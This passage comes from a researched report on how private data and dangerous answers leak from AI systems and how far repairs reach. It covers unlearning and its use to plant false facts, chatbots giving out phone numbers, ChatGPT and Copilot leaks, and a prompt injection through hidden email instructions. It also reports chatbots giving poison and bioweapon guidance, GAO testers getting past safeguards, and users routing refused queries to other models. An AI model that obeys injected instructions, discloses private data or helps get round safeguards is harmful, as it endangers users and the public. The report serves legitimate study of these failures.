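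However, four people's details are very little to retrain on, and Deeb and Roger's attempt might have failed with so few. The team invented 29 of the 50 people in its main dataset and had to add their details to the models by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger warn that testing on facts added this way can make unlearning look more reliable than it is for facts from a model's original training. The GPT-4o-mini test used only public figures' birthdays and the addresses of well-known buildings, because OpenAI's safeguards already blocked private home addresses.

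Whiteout also makes the model state something false about a real person. A wrong birthday may be harmless when a stranger asks, but it is less harmless if a hospital's software relies on the answer. The team made models give a false address for the White House with only five example sentences, so the same method could be used to plant propaganda. A company offering such repairs would have to verify who was asking, and would have to learn the true detail to remove it.

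The method depends on the detail having already disappeared from the public web, since a chatbot with a search tool could otherwise look it up. It also cannot undo a disclosure. The team cites a case in which xAI's chatbot Grok publicly revealed a performer's legal name and birth date, exposing her to harassment. Overwriting her birth date in Grok now would not affect anyone who has already read it.

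### Retraining can expose someone else

Retraining from scratch is the surest way to remove a person's data, but it is expensive, and the developer must first find every copy of the data, including copies on other pages. The retrained model can also output personal data that the old one did not.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) reports that when some people's details were removed from the training data and the model was retrained, it memorized other people's details that it had not memorized before. In one experiment, adding personal data increased the memorization of details about other people already in the dataset by about 7.5 times. Details that appeared later in training could also make the model reproduce similar-looking ones it had seen earlier.

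Memorization therefore depends partly on the other training data, so deleting one record affects whether the model memorizes others. Suppose 100 people ask a company to remove their email addresses, and it retrains the model without them. Testing only those 100 addresses could show that none of them leak, even though the model has begun to reproduce the address of someone who made no request. The company would have to test for everyone's data again after each round of removals.

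Some developers try to avoid the problem with differentially private training, which mathematically guarantees a strict limit on how much any single item can influence the weights. This makes training more expensive and the model less accurate. The Chicago team knows of it working in smaller research models but doubts that the leading developers will adopt it. A developer also has to choose it before training begins.

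### Why developers cannot patch published weights

The developer of a model with published weights can release a repaired file, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it, because the model runs without contacting the developer. Many people also train and publish their own versions, so the original weights remain in models the developer may never hear of.

The available fixes are also weaker for a model that people can download. An output filter is a separate program, so a person running the model at home can leave it out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone with the file can undo it with a little further training.

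People who have the weights can also search them more thoroughly. Commercial services reveal little about the probabilities of different tokens and limit how users can choose among them, whereas researchers with a downloaded model can see the probabilities and choose tokens freely. In earlier work, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly the whole of the first Harry Potter novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and could repeat the extraction with the same result every time. The Chicago team found that Llama 3.2, another model with published weights, gave a precise birthday for each of the 28 public figures they asked about.

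Whiteout withstood attacks by someone who had the repaired weights, so it could help a developer who used it before publishing a model. If the original model is public, the repair may draw attention to the people it was meant to protect. Someone with both versions could ask each for the same 10,000 people's addresses and look for answers that changed. The changed answers would point to those who had asked for protection, and the original would still give their true addresses.

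People who put prevention first are largely right about published weights. A developer has to remove or overwrite personal data before the first download, because no later fix reaches every copy.

### Real phone numbers from chatbots

In 2026, several people found out that chatbots were giving strangers their phone numbers. Three PhD researchers, Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. The journalist Eileen Guo covered their ongoing work in *MIT Technology Review* that May, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Guo also described a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number.

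It is often hard to tell whether a model memorized a number or found it during the conversation. After reading Guo's article, the journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him a real one that he had used for many years before moving to Australia, along with an old address. Novak (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that both appeared in an online PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016, where ChatGPT had apparently found them. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one that belonged to a different Matt Novak.

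If ChatGPT found the PDF through live search, the number may not have been in its weights, and unlearning would not have stopped the disclosure. Taking down the PDF or filtering the output might have. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak his number, but their refusals do not show whether the models had memorized it. Perplexity did readily give out his username on the messaging service Signal.

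A case in Spain is harder to explain. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* that Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, received at least eight messages or calls meant for various businesses between August and October 2026. The first came from a woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Other people contacted him about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. Most of the cases he could trace came from Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

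One woman messaged Fernando to ask the price of an intimate medical treatment. Her message described her symptoms and showed her name and photograph. Gemini or another chatbot had probably given her a wrong number, so she told a stranger about her health. Fernando blocked her at once, but he had already read the message.

Google told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that the number might be a hallucination, something the model made up, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher, thought this possible even though the number kept recurring. Language models do not choose digits evenly, so they may invent some combinations repeatedly. Fernando has had the number only since 2021 and suspects that it used to belong to a business. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought the number might have appeared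 on commercial web pages and ended up in the data the chatbots use.

An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which makes live search a less likely explanation. Two companies' models gave out the same number, which fits Petrini's suggestion somewhat better than Google's, since both companies train on much of the same web. But ChatGPT was involved in only one known case, and nobody outside the companies can check their training data.

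The right repair depends on whether the models memorized the number or made it up. If they memorized it from old business pages, Google and OpenAI could remove those pages before training their next models, and perhaps overwrite the number in the current ones. If they made it up, the training data contains nothing to delete. Whiteout, which breaks the link between one person and one detail, would be awkward in either case because the models linked Fernando's number to a pharmacy, a restaurant and several other businesses.

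A filter that blocks Fernando's number would help whatever the cause. It would only hide the number, but that is enough for him. Google and OpenAI would each have to apply it to every product that can produce the number, as would any other company whose model had picked it up. Petrini said that he could ask Google and OpenAI to remove the number under European data protection law.

Fernando told *El País* that his greatest concern is not knowing who else might be given his number. He could change it, but phone companies reassign old numbers, and the next person to get his might start hearing from the pharmacy's customers. If Fernando is right about who had the number before him, he started getting the calls the same way.

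## How far private material spreads before a leak is closed

Engineers can usually close a leak in the software around a model, like the one at the clinic, more completely than they can remove memorized data. For such leaks, the dispute is whether they can do so before other people save copies. Five faults in OpenAI's and Microsoft's products since 2023 provide some of the dates and numbers needed to judge this, though rarely all of them.

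### Replies that reach the wrong user

A service like ChatGPT answers many people at once, and its servers use some of the same memory and connections for different users. If the software matches a reply to the wrong request, one user can receive another's data.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a fault that showed some ChatGPT users other people's account information on March 20, 2023. The servers fetched this information over a pool of shared connections. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for replies, and the software matched them by their order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next person's request could pick it up. That person usually saw an error because the reply was the wrong type of data, but occasionally it was the right type and they saw a stranger's details.

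At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI changed its servers and accidentally caused many more cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of strangers' chats. Until 10 a.m., paying subscribers who opened their account page might also see someone else's name, email address, payment address and partial card details. Some confirmation emails went to the wrong subscribers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day, fixed the fault and added a check that the data matched the user who requested it.

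OpenAI calculated that the fault might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active in those nine hours, and it believed that very few strangers had seen any. It used its records to identify and contact the people whose data was at risk. This is a good result for such an incident. However, the faulty software was in use before March 20, and OpenAI could not rule out a few earlier cases, so the exposure may have lasted longer than nine hours. The misdirected emails had also left OpenAI's systems, and its account mentions no attempt to have the recipients delete them.

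A more recent case may have a similar cause. According to a write-up titled *URGENT*, Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him detailed information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. The bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security faults, rated his report critical and paid him $2,000. The write-up suggests that data may have crossed between users on shared servers, but does not establish this.

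### Assistants that read too much

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, is useful largely because it can search a company's emails, documents and meeting notes. Companies limit its use of these with permissions, which determine which files each employee may open, and confidentiality labels, which can block the assistant from using a file even if the employee may open it. A permissions failure might let an employee learn a colleague's salary. If only the labels fail, the AI processes material the company wanted to keep out of it, but the employee can't see anything new.

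*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a coding error let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' sent and draft folders. Microsoft identified the fault on January 21 and began rolling out a fix in early February. The fault did not affect inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), although sent messages presumably included earlier emails written by other people.

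Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." If that is correct, there was no disclosure in the sense used here, so headlines about exposed confidential emails made the fault sound worse than it probably was. The fault does show that a company can set a rule for its assistant and not find out for some time that the assistant is not following it. A similar error in the permissions would have shown those emails to colleagues.

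### Copies in search caches

Search engines keep copies of the pages they index. If a page's owner later makes it private, the copy may survive, and an AI assistant connected to the search engine may still be able to read it.

Lasso, a company that sells AI security products, accidentally left one of its repositories, an online folder of code, public on GitHub for a short time. After making it private, Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot still reproduced its contents, apparently from a copy saved by Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

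Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes the company's search for other cases. Lasso listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, checked which had since disappeared, and searched Bing for saved copies. It recovered material from 20,580 repositories and counted 16,290 affected organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft itself. The material included more than 300 access keys and other credentials. Some owners may have deleted their repositories because they no longer needed them, so the total probably overstates how much was secret. The keys were a clearer danger, and Lasso advised their owners to cancel them.

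Lasso (2025) says in a press statement that it told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024 and that Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's saved copies in January 2025. In its research report, however, Lasso says that Microsoft acted within two weeks. Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and considered Bing's behaviour acceptable, but still restricted access to the copies.

The repair stopped people from opening the saved copies, but Copilot could still read them. On January 14, 2025, Lasso's researchers read that Microsoft was suing a group over a tool for getting around its AI safeguards, and that the tool's code was no longer on GitHub. They asked Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, for the code and received it.

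### Hidden instructions and hostile links

Outsiders can also cause a leak on purpose, as when hidden instructions in a support ticket led an agent to copy out private records. Emails can carry such instructions too. Briefly's *OpenAI plugs ShadowLeak bug in ChatGPT* describes a case that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT's research agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the only trace for the victim or the victim's employer to notice would have been an ordinary request, such as one to summarise the day's emails.

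In October 2026, the security company Parameter found a flaw in ChatGPT's website that an attacker could exploit with a single link. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, reports that if a signed-in user opened a specially prepared shared conversation, the attacker could read the user's private chats and act through the user's account. Parameter reported the flaw on October 18. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), OpenAI confirmed it on October 21, raised its severity rating to critical, fixed it on October 26 and paid Parameter $5,000.

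Parameter tested the flaw only between separate accounts and reported no use of it against real people, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described another flaw, since patched, that could leak chats even in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

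### Sharing features that users misread

Sometimes the software works as its designers intended, but users misunderstand it. ChatGPT conversations are private by default, but clicking "Share" puts a copy on a public page, whose address the user can send to a friend. CPO Magazine likens this to sharing an online document with a few chosen people. However, anyone with the address can open the page, and strangers can find it without the address if a search engine lists it.

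Several companies have exposed users' chatbot conversations. Nolan (2025) reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, including medical questions and at least one password. Grok's share button had no warning that the chats could become public, and two users whom *Forbes* contacted did not know that theirs had. Meta's AI app published shared chats in a public feed, which many users had not expected. Google had also let conversations with its chatbot Bard appear in search results and removed them in 2023, two years before OpenAI had the same problem.

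### The shared ChatGPT conversations of 2025

OpenAI's share function came with a checkbox that let search engines list the conversation. CPO Magazine could not establish when this began. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* (2025) notes that OpenAI's website apparently once said shared links were not designed to appear in public search results.

On July 30, 2025, *Fast Company* reported that thousands of shared conversations were appearing on Google. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI at first thought the labelling was "sufficiently clear". But by July 31, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, had announced that it was removing the checkbox. Stuckey called the feature a short-lived experiment that had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

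The ethicist Carissa Véliz objected to the experiment itself. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* quotes her accusing technology companies of treating the public as guinea pigs: "they try it out on the population, and see if somebody complains." Her criticism of learning from deployment accurately describes how OpenAI found out about this problem. The company reacted within about a day of journalists complaining on users' behalf.

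OpenAI also asked Google to delist the conversations. It added tags to the pages telling search engines to leave them out of results, according to Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online* (2025). Nearly 50,000 conversations soon disappeared from Google's results.

Delisting a page does not delete it. Cox (2025), in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, reported on August 5 that the conversations were still on ChatGPT's website. By then, an anonymous researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of them, a figure OpenAI did not dispute. Many were harmless, such as requests for help with LinkedIn posts, but others contained what appeared to be confidential contracts, or questions about failing relationships that included people's names.

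Another large set was in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine saves web pages and lets anyone read them. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that the archive held 110,000 complete shared ChatGPT conversations, which anyone who knew the address could read. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, said that if OpenAI asked for the pages to be excluded, "we would probably honor that request", but that OpenAI had not asked. Digital Digging contacted OpenAI and got no answer.

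The Archive eventually removed the conversations. *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine*, by the reporter Hakan, describes compiling a list of 101,464 archived pages and running a program that slowly downloaded more than 10,000 of them over about three days. When Hakan tried to fetch the rest a few days later, the Archive refused every request, and it became clear that the conversations were gone. Hakan doesn't give a date or reason for the removal. The account mentions an analysis that the *Washington Post* published on November 12, 2025, and the sequel to Hakan's account appeared on December 12, so the Archive had removed the conversations by then. OpenAI may have made the request that Graham had invited, or the Archive may have acted on its own.

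The pages stayed in the Archive after OpenAI had fixed the problem on Google. Some of the later copying was avoidable, because Graham had publicly described how OpenAI could probably get the pages taken down, and asking that day would have taken the company very little effort.

### Who kept copies

The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Hakan still had about 15,000 pages (Hakan, 2025, *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*). The *Washington Post* had downloaded 93,268 conversations from the Archive and studied the 47,000 that were mainly in English (De Vynck and Merrill, *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for*). In these, users had given ChatGPT more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers, some public and others apparently private.

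A research group at Indiana University went further and published its collection. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, used the Archive to find the addresses of shared conversations, then saved the contents of those pages. They gathered 142,808 conversations from five chatbots, including 102,740 from ChatGPT, so that researchers could study how people use these products. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and had a language model check the results.

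Copies were still circulating a year after OpenAI's repair. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a version of the collection downloaded on August 1, 2026, which contained 94,086 ChatGPT conversations. Yan and colleagues regard these as conversations that people chose to share, which is surely true of many, but nobody can tell from a page whether its author understood who could read it. Removing names also may not protect someone whose story is unusual enough for a colleague or relative to recognise.

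| Known holder | Collection |
|---|---|
| Anonymous researcher described by Cox | Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations |
| *Washington Post* | 93,268 ChatGPT conversations |
| Hakan | About 15,000 archived ChatGPT pages |
| Yan and colleagues | 102,740 ChatGPT conversations, plus about 40,000 from other chatbots |

Another collector, whose account is in the AI Incident Database, retrieved 143,142 shared links from several chatbots. Most of the collectors used the Archive to find the pages, so their collections must overlap a great deal, and adding the figures together would count many conversations several times.

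The number of copies is also a poor measure of the danger to any one person. De Vynck and Merrill describe a user who asked ChatGPT to help write a police report about a husband who had threatened the user's life. The conversation included the user's name and address and the names of their children. The main danger to this person is that the husband will find the page. He is far more likely to search for a name on Google than to download 100,000 files from an archive, so delisting the page may have removed most of the danger, even though several strangers still have a copy. People who favour fast repair could fairly cite this as a success.

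Delisting protects people much less from an adversary willing to search a large collection. In The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025), Pradeep Sanyal, who advises company boards on AI, points out that some of the conversations contained political dissent in authoritarian countries and could put the people who wrote them at risk. A security service could download the whole collection and search it later for such conversations.

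### Detection time and repair time

The five main faults look quite different when their dates are set side by side.

| Fault | Start | Detection | Repair | People affected | Copies known to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT session mix-up | 1 a.m. on March 20, 2023; possibly earlier | By about 10 a.m. the same day | Service offline that day; patch within days | Payment details of up to 1.2% of subscribers active in the nine hours | Possibly some misdirected emails |
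| Shared ChatGPT conversations | Unknown | Press report on July 30, 2025 | Removal of the checkbox announced by July 31; Archive copies gone by December 12 | Authors of about 100,000 conversations, and people they named | Several collections, one of them public |
| Private code through Copilot | 2024 or earlier | Lasso began investigating in August 2024 and told Microsoft in November | Public access closed by January 2025; Copilot still had access on January 14 | 16,290 organisations, by Lasso's count | Bing's saved copies, and any that Lasso kept |
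| Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unknown | January 21, 2026 | Fix began in early February | Number unpublished; no unauthorised access, according to Microsoft | None |
| ChatGPT web flaw | Unknown | Reported on October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | None known | None |

The shared conversations fit the earlier model of holders, in which a fast repair achieves little when detection is slow. Those that the *Washington Post* collected date back to June 2024, so some may have been public for more than a year before *Fast Company* wrote about them. Even if search engines could have listed them for only 30 days, making the one-day repair instant would have shortened the exposure by about 3%.

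OpenAI noticed the session mix-up much sooner, within about nine hours of the server change. The damage was apparently small, partly because of the quick detection and partly because the fault showed a stranger's details to one user at a time, and most of those users had no wish to keep them. The shared conversations were on public web pages, which automated programs save whether or not anyone reads them. Such a page can end up in an archive within nine hours, so equally quick detection might have protected people much less in 2025.

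For the other faults, much of the known delay came after detection. Microsoft took at least 11 days to begin fixing the email fault, and OpenAI took eight to fix the web flaw. The harm from these delays depends on who else knew about the fault. If only Parameter knew, the eight days probably harmed nobody. If a criminal had found the same flaw in September, a faster repair would have protected the users attacked between October 18 and 26, but not those attacked earlier.

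Outsiders found three of the five faults. *Fast Company*, Lasso and Parameter each reported their findings to the company concerned or to the public, which made a repair possible. Three known cases cannot establish how often outsiders report what they find.

Lasso's case also shows that a repair date can mislead. Microsoft closed the route that people used but not the one that Copilot used, so the material was still exposed after the official fix. OpenAI similarly dealt with Google but left the archived pages in place. Both companies reduced the number of people likely to see the material, but neither had yet dealt with every copy it could reasonably have been expected to know about.

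### Copies that nobody counts

All the known holders of the ChatGPT conversations told someone that they had copies. People who collected the conversations for fraud or blackmail would have kept quiet. If one collector in ten goes public, a figure used here only for illustration, the five described above would imply about 50 in total. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it is probably lowest among the collectors who would do the most harm.

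The people whose conversations leaked have even less information about the spread. Growtika notes that ChatGPT did not tell users when a search engine had listed their page or how many people had viewed it. OpenAI could in principle have counted visits to its own website, but not visits to the Archive's copies.

The lack of known victims of the web flaw is similarly weak evidence. Parameter can vouch only for its own tests. An attacker's code would have had the same access as the real ChatGPT site and acted through the victim's own session, so OpenAI may have had trouble telling a theft from normal use.

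Some products send private material to other companies as part of their ordinary operation, so there is no fault to discover and no patch that would stop the copying. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites an audit which found that AI browser extensions were sending users' questions and identifying details to outside tracking companies. Another audit looked at the outside services connected to custom versions of ChatGPT and found that only 5.8% disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies.

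The choice of incidents may also distort the comparison in either direction. Journalists have little reason to write about a leak that a company closed before anyone saved a copy, so the well-known cases may be worse than the typical one. But the table also omits leaks that are still open because nobody has noticed them, so it may instead understate how long material typically stays exposed.

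## Dangerous answers given before safeguards were tightened

When a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions, the answer usually stays in the user's chat history and the company's logs. It rarely appears on a public page where a researcher could count the copies. Nearly everything outsiders know about such answers therefore comes from employees, hired testers and the companies' own reports.

### The ChatGPT answers of 2025

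On July 25, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI said most questions were about poisons. Some answers were clear enough for a high school student to follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate".

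OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It told the *Journal* that it refers such conversations to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger. It also said it tests its models before release, designs them to decline harmful requests, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It has since strengthened its safeguards to block such requests, according to *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026), a Korean summary of the *Journal*'s report.

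In June 2025, OpenAI promised not to release models with this level of biological ability until it was satisfied that it had mitigated the risks. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that the company internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer, then lowered the rating in the autumn even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after its release. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. People who put prevention first can reasonably reply that one company's judgment failed, since OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

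Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people received usable instructions. "Hundreds" refers to people who asked and whose questions came to light. 이 notes that they did not all get equally detailed answers, and that the number who got the worst ones is not public. The figure also excludes anyone OpenAI's monitoring missed. The number of people who have usable instructions could therefore be much smaller than the headline figure, or larger. It is also unclear how long the exposure lasted, because Pearl dates the questions to summer 2025, while The Decoder says they have arrived since then.

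The risk depends heavily on the missing figure, the number of people who received usable answers. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that one holder in 1,000 is both able and willing to do harm. The chance that the recipients include at least one such person is about 26% if 300 people received usable answers and about 3% if 30 did. The real proportion may be higher than one in 1,000, since people who ask how to make a poison are not a random sample of the public.

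What the users did next is also unclear. One reportedly mentioned harming a relative while asking about a toxic substance, but 이 reports that nobody has confirmed whether such users were preparing a crime or just testing the chatbot. Neither Pearl nor 이 links an attack to the answers, but this is only mildly reassuring because OpenAI had not told the police about the users, so the police had no particular reason to look for a link.

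### Transcripts from expert testers

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reprints an April 2026 *New York Times* report that drew on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. The scientists were looking for faults, and some worked for the AI companies. The transcripts show what a chatbot could tell an expert with a lot of patience, but not how many members of the public received such answers.

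David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested one company's chatbot before its release. It told him how to alter a pathogen and then how to attack the public with it, including details he had not thought to ask about. The company then added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient, but it could not make him forget what he had learned. The disclosure was still about as safe as such a failure can be, because the company knew the only recipient, who had signed a confidentiality agreement and asked the *Times* to withhold the details.

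Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, had similar conversations with several chatbots. He thinks companies should withhold a wider range of biological information from everyone except approved users. In 2023, he helped prepare a demonstration in which ChatGPT gave accurate instructions for assembling a dangerous pathogen. A colleague took the unassembled materials to a White House meeting. Nearly three years later, *Times* reporters got past ChatGPT's safeguards and found that it would still discuss details of the same virus.

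OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Whether that is true depends on what was already public and what else an attacker would need. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. That change would protect against future users, but the scientist who had asked Gemini's research tool for a virus protocol already had 8,000 words of instructions, some of them inaccurate.

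The *Times* also described one apparent real user. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of preparing a lethal toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. The lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the information he wanted was already available online.

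### Covert tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the United States Congress, also tested whether ordinary chatbots would help plan an attack. In spring 2026, its staff tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO dated its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), October 16 and released it on November 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

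GAO assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced information that the agency considered feasible after checking it through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO does not reveal which company's chatbot gave which answers. Officials from the companies generally said they would continue to improve safety.

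Each chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got around them each time. If the user had been a real attacker, staff at each company might have followed up on these reactions. But they would have had to act quickly, because every plan took less than 12 hours. Even Sangfor's automated process, which updates a safety classifier in 16 to 24 hours, would have finished too late to stop a plan that prompted the update.

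### Misuse that Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity by real users that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The people involved in those cases were working scientists who used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not allege that they intended harm.

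News coverage emphasised the misuse that Anthropic had blocked, but its classifiers fully blocked very little of this work.

| Subject of the research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Data analysis and help with planning, from weaker models |
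| Viruses related to smallpox | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Mostly let it through | A catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly let it through | Help with the research and progress reports |

Anthropic says it designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts whose work might lead to either a medicine or a poison. Companies often cannot tell from a request alone which of these the user wants, so Anthropic now argues that they should offer the most advanced biological help only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

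Companies rarely publish such cases, and Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish any involving possible biological weapons work. It chose the cases because they were unusual, so they do not show how common such use is. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

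### What remains possible after the answer

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the company's usual response as detecting misuse, investigating it, identifying who is responsible, banning the accounts, improving the safeguards and sharing the findings. Improving the safeguards protects against later users, while the other steps may limit what a user who has already received a dangerous answer does with it.

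The company has to find the conversation first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems scan for signs of harmful activity and trained staff review what the systems flag. Once a company knows of one dangerous answer, it can also search its stored conversations for similar answers and list the people who received them. That would partly meet the first condition for recall, which is knowing everyone who has the information.

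The search works only if the company has kept the conversations. For some business services, the company promises to keep none, and in Anthropic's case involving the mosquito-borne virus, a platform serving dozens of life scientists used such a service to hide its content. The company may also be unable to tell who is using an account. The grant application on smallpox-related viruses came from one of a reseller's more than a dozen unrelated customers, who all appeared to Anthropic as a single account.

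Reviewers then have to judge whether the answer would work and what the user wanted it for. Judging whether it would work requires experts, and each expert who reads a dangerous answer then has the information too, as happened with those who called ChatGPT's answers deadly accurate. Judging intent is less reliable for the most capable users. Anthropic observes that a person who openly states a wish to cause harm is often not very sophisticated, while a skilled one can present the same work as medicine.

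The company can then ban the account. Anthropic's report describes a case involving conventional weapons, in which a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. When a test launch apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. A ban ends that sort of help, which may matter a great deal in a long project, where the first answer seldom solves every problem. But the user keeps everything earlier answers provided. The group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude, and the ban did not affect those tools.

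A banned user can also come back or go elsewhere. Anthropic removed the accounts behind the virus research platform in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that concealed its location. The operator regained access within days. The platform's developer then changed the software so that questions Claude would probably refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic had shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities, which gives them a chance to act, but its ban does not apply to other companies' models.

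If the danger seems serious, the company can refer the user to the police, who can interview the user, search a home and seize a computer or written notes. This may remove some copies of the answer, though not the user's memory of it. More importantly, it may stop the user from acting on the answer.

Finally, suppliers and the police can watch for purchases of the materials that the instructions require, which an AI company normally cannot see. DNA screening would catch some dangerous orders, but most of the questions in the *Journal*'s case were about poisons, many of which a person can make without ordering any DNA. For those, investigators would need to know whose purchases to look at, and that depends on whether the company told them.

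### When companies go to the police

US federal law does not require an AI company to report a user who asks how to make a weapon, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Companies therefore set their own thresholds for reporting users.

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". After consulting mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, it relaxed how it applies this test, so a conversation can now meet it even if the user doesn't mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under a separate policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) hands over user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

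Anthropic likewise requires valid legal process for government requests, except in emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death. But under a newer privacy policy, effective July 8, 2026, it may share users' personal data with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for one of four listed purposes. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026) notes that no court order is needed and that the policy applies to consumer accounts but not business ones.

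A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shows the risk of a high threshold for referrals, although the known failure there was an unreported warning sign, not a dangerous answer. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, months before the shooting. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered a referral but had not found credible and imminent planning. OpenAI discovered a second account after the attacker's name became public. It said it would have referred the first account under its revised rules.

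Imminence is an awkward test for hazardous information. A person who threatens to attack a school tomorrow clearly meets it, but one who has just received instructions for making a pathogen may need months to obtain equipment and practise, and may never mention a date. By the time the danger is imminent, that person may no longer be talking to the chatbot, particularly if the company has banned them. A company that waits for clear evidence of an attack may therefore lose access to the conversations most likely to provide it.

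Some proposals would take part of the decision away from companies. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article, argues for a law requiring them to report clear threats, with an independent expert body to review difficult cases. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. A report that a model gave out dangerous instructions would alert the government to the fault, but would not necessarily identify the people who received them.

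### The objection to wider referral

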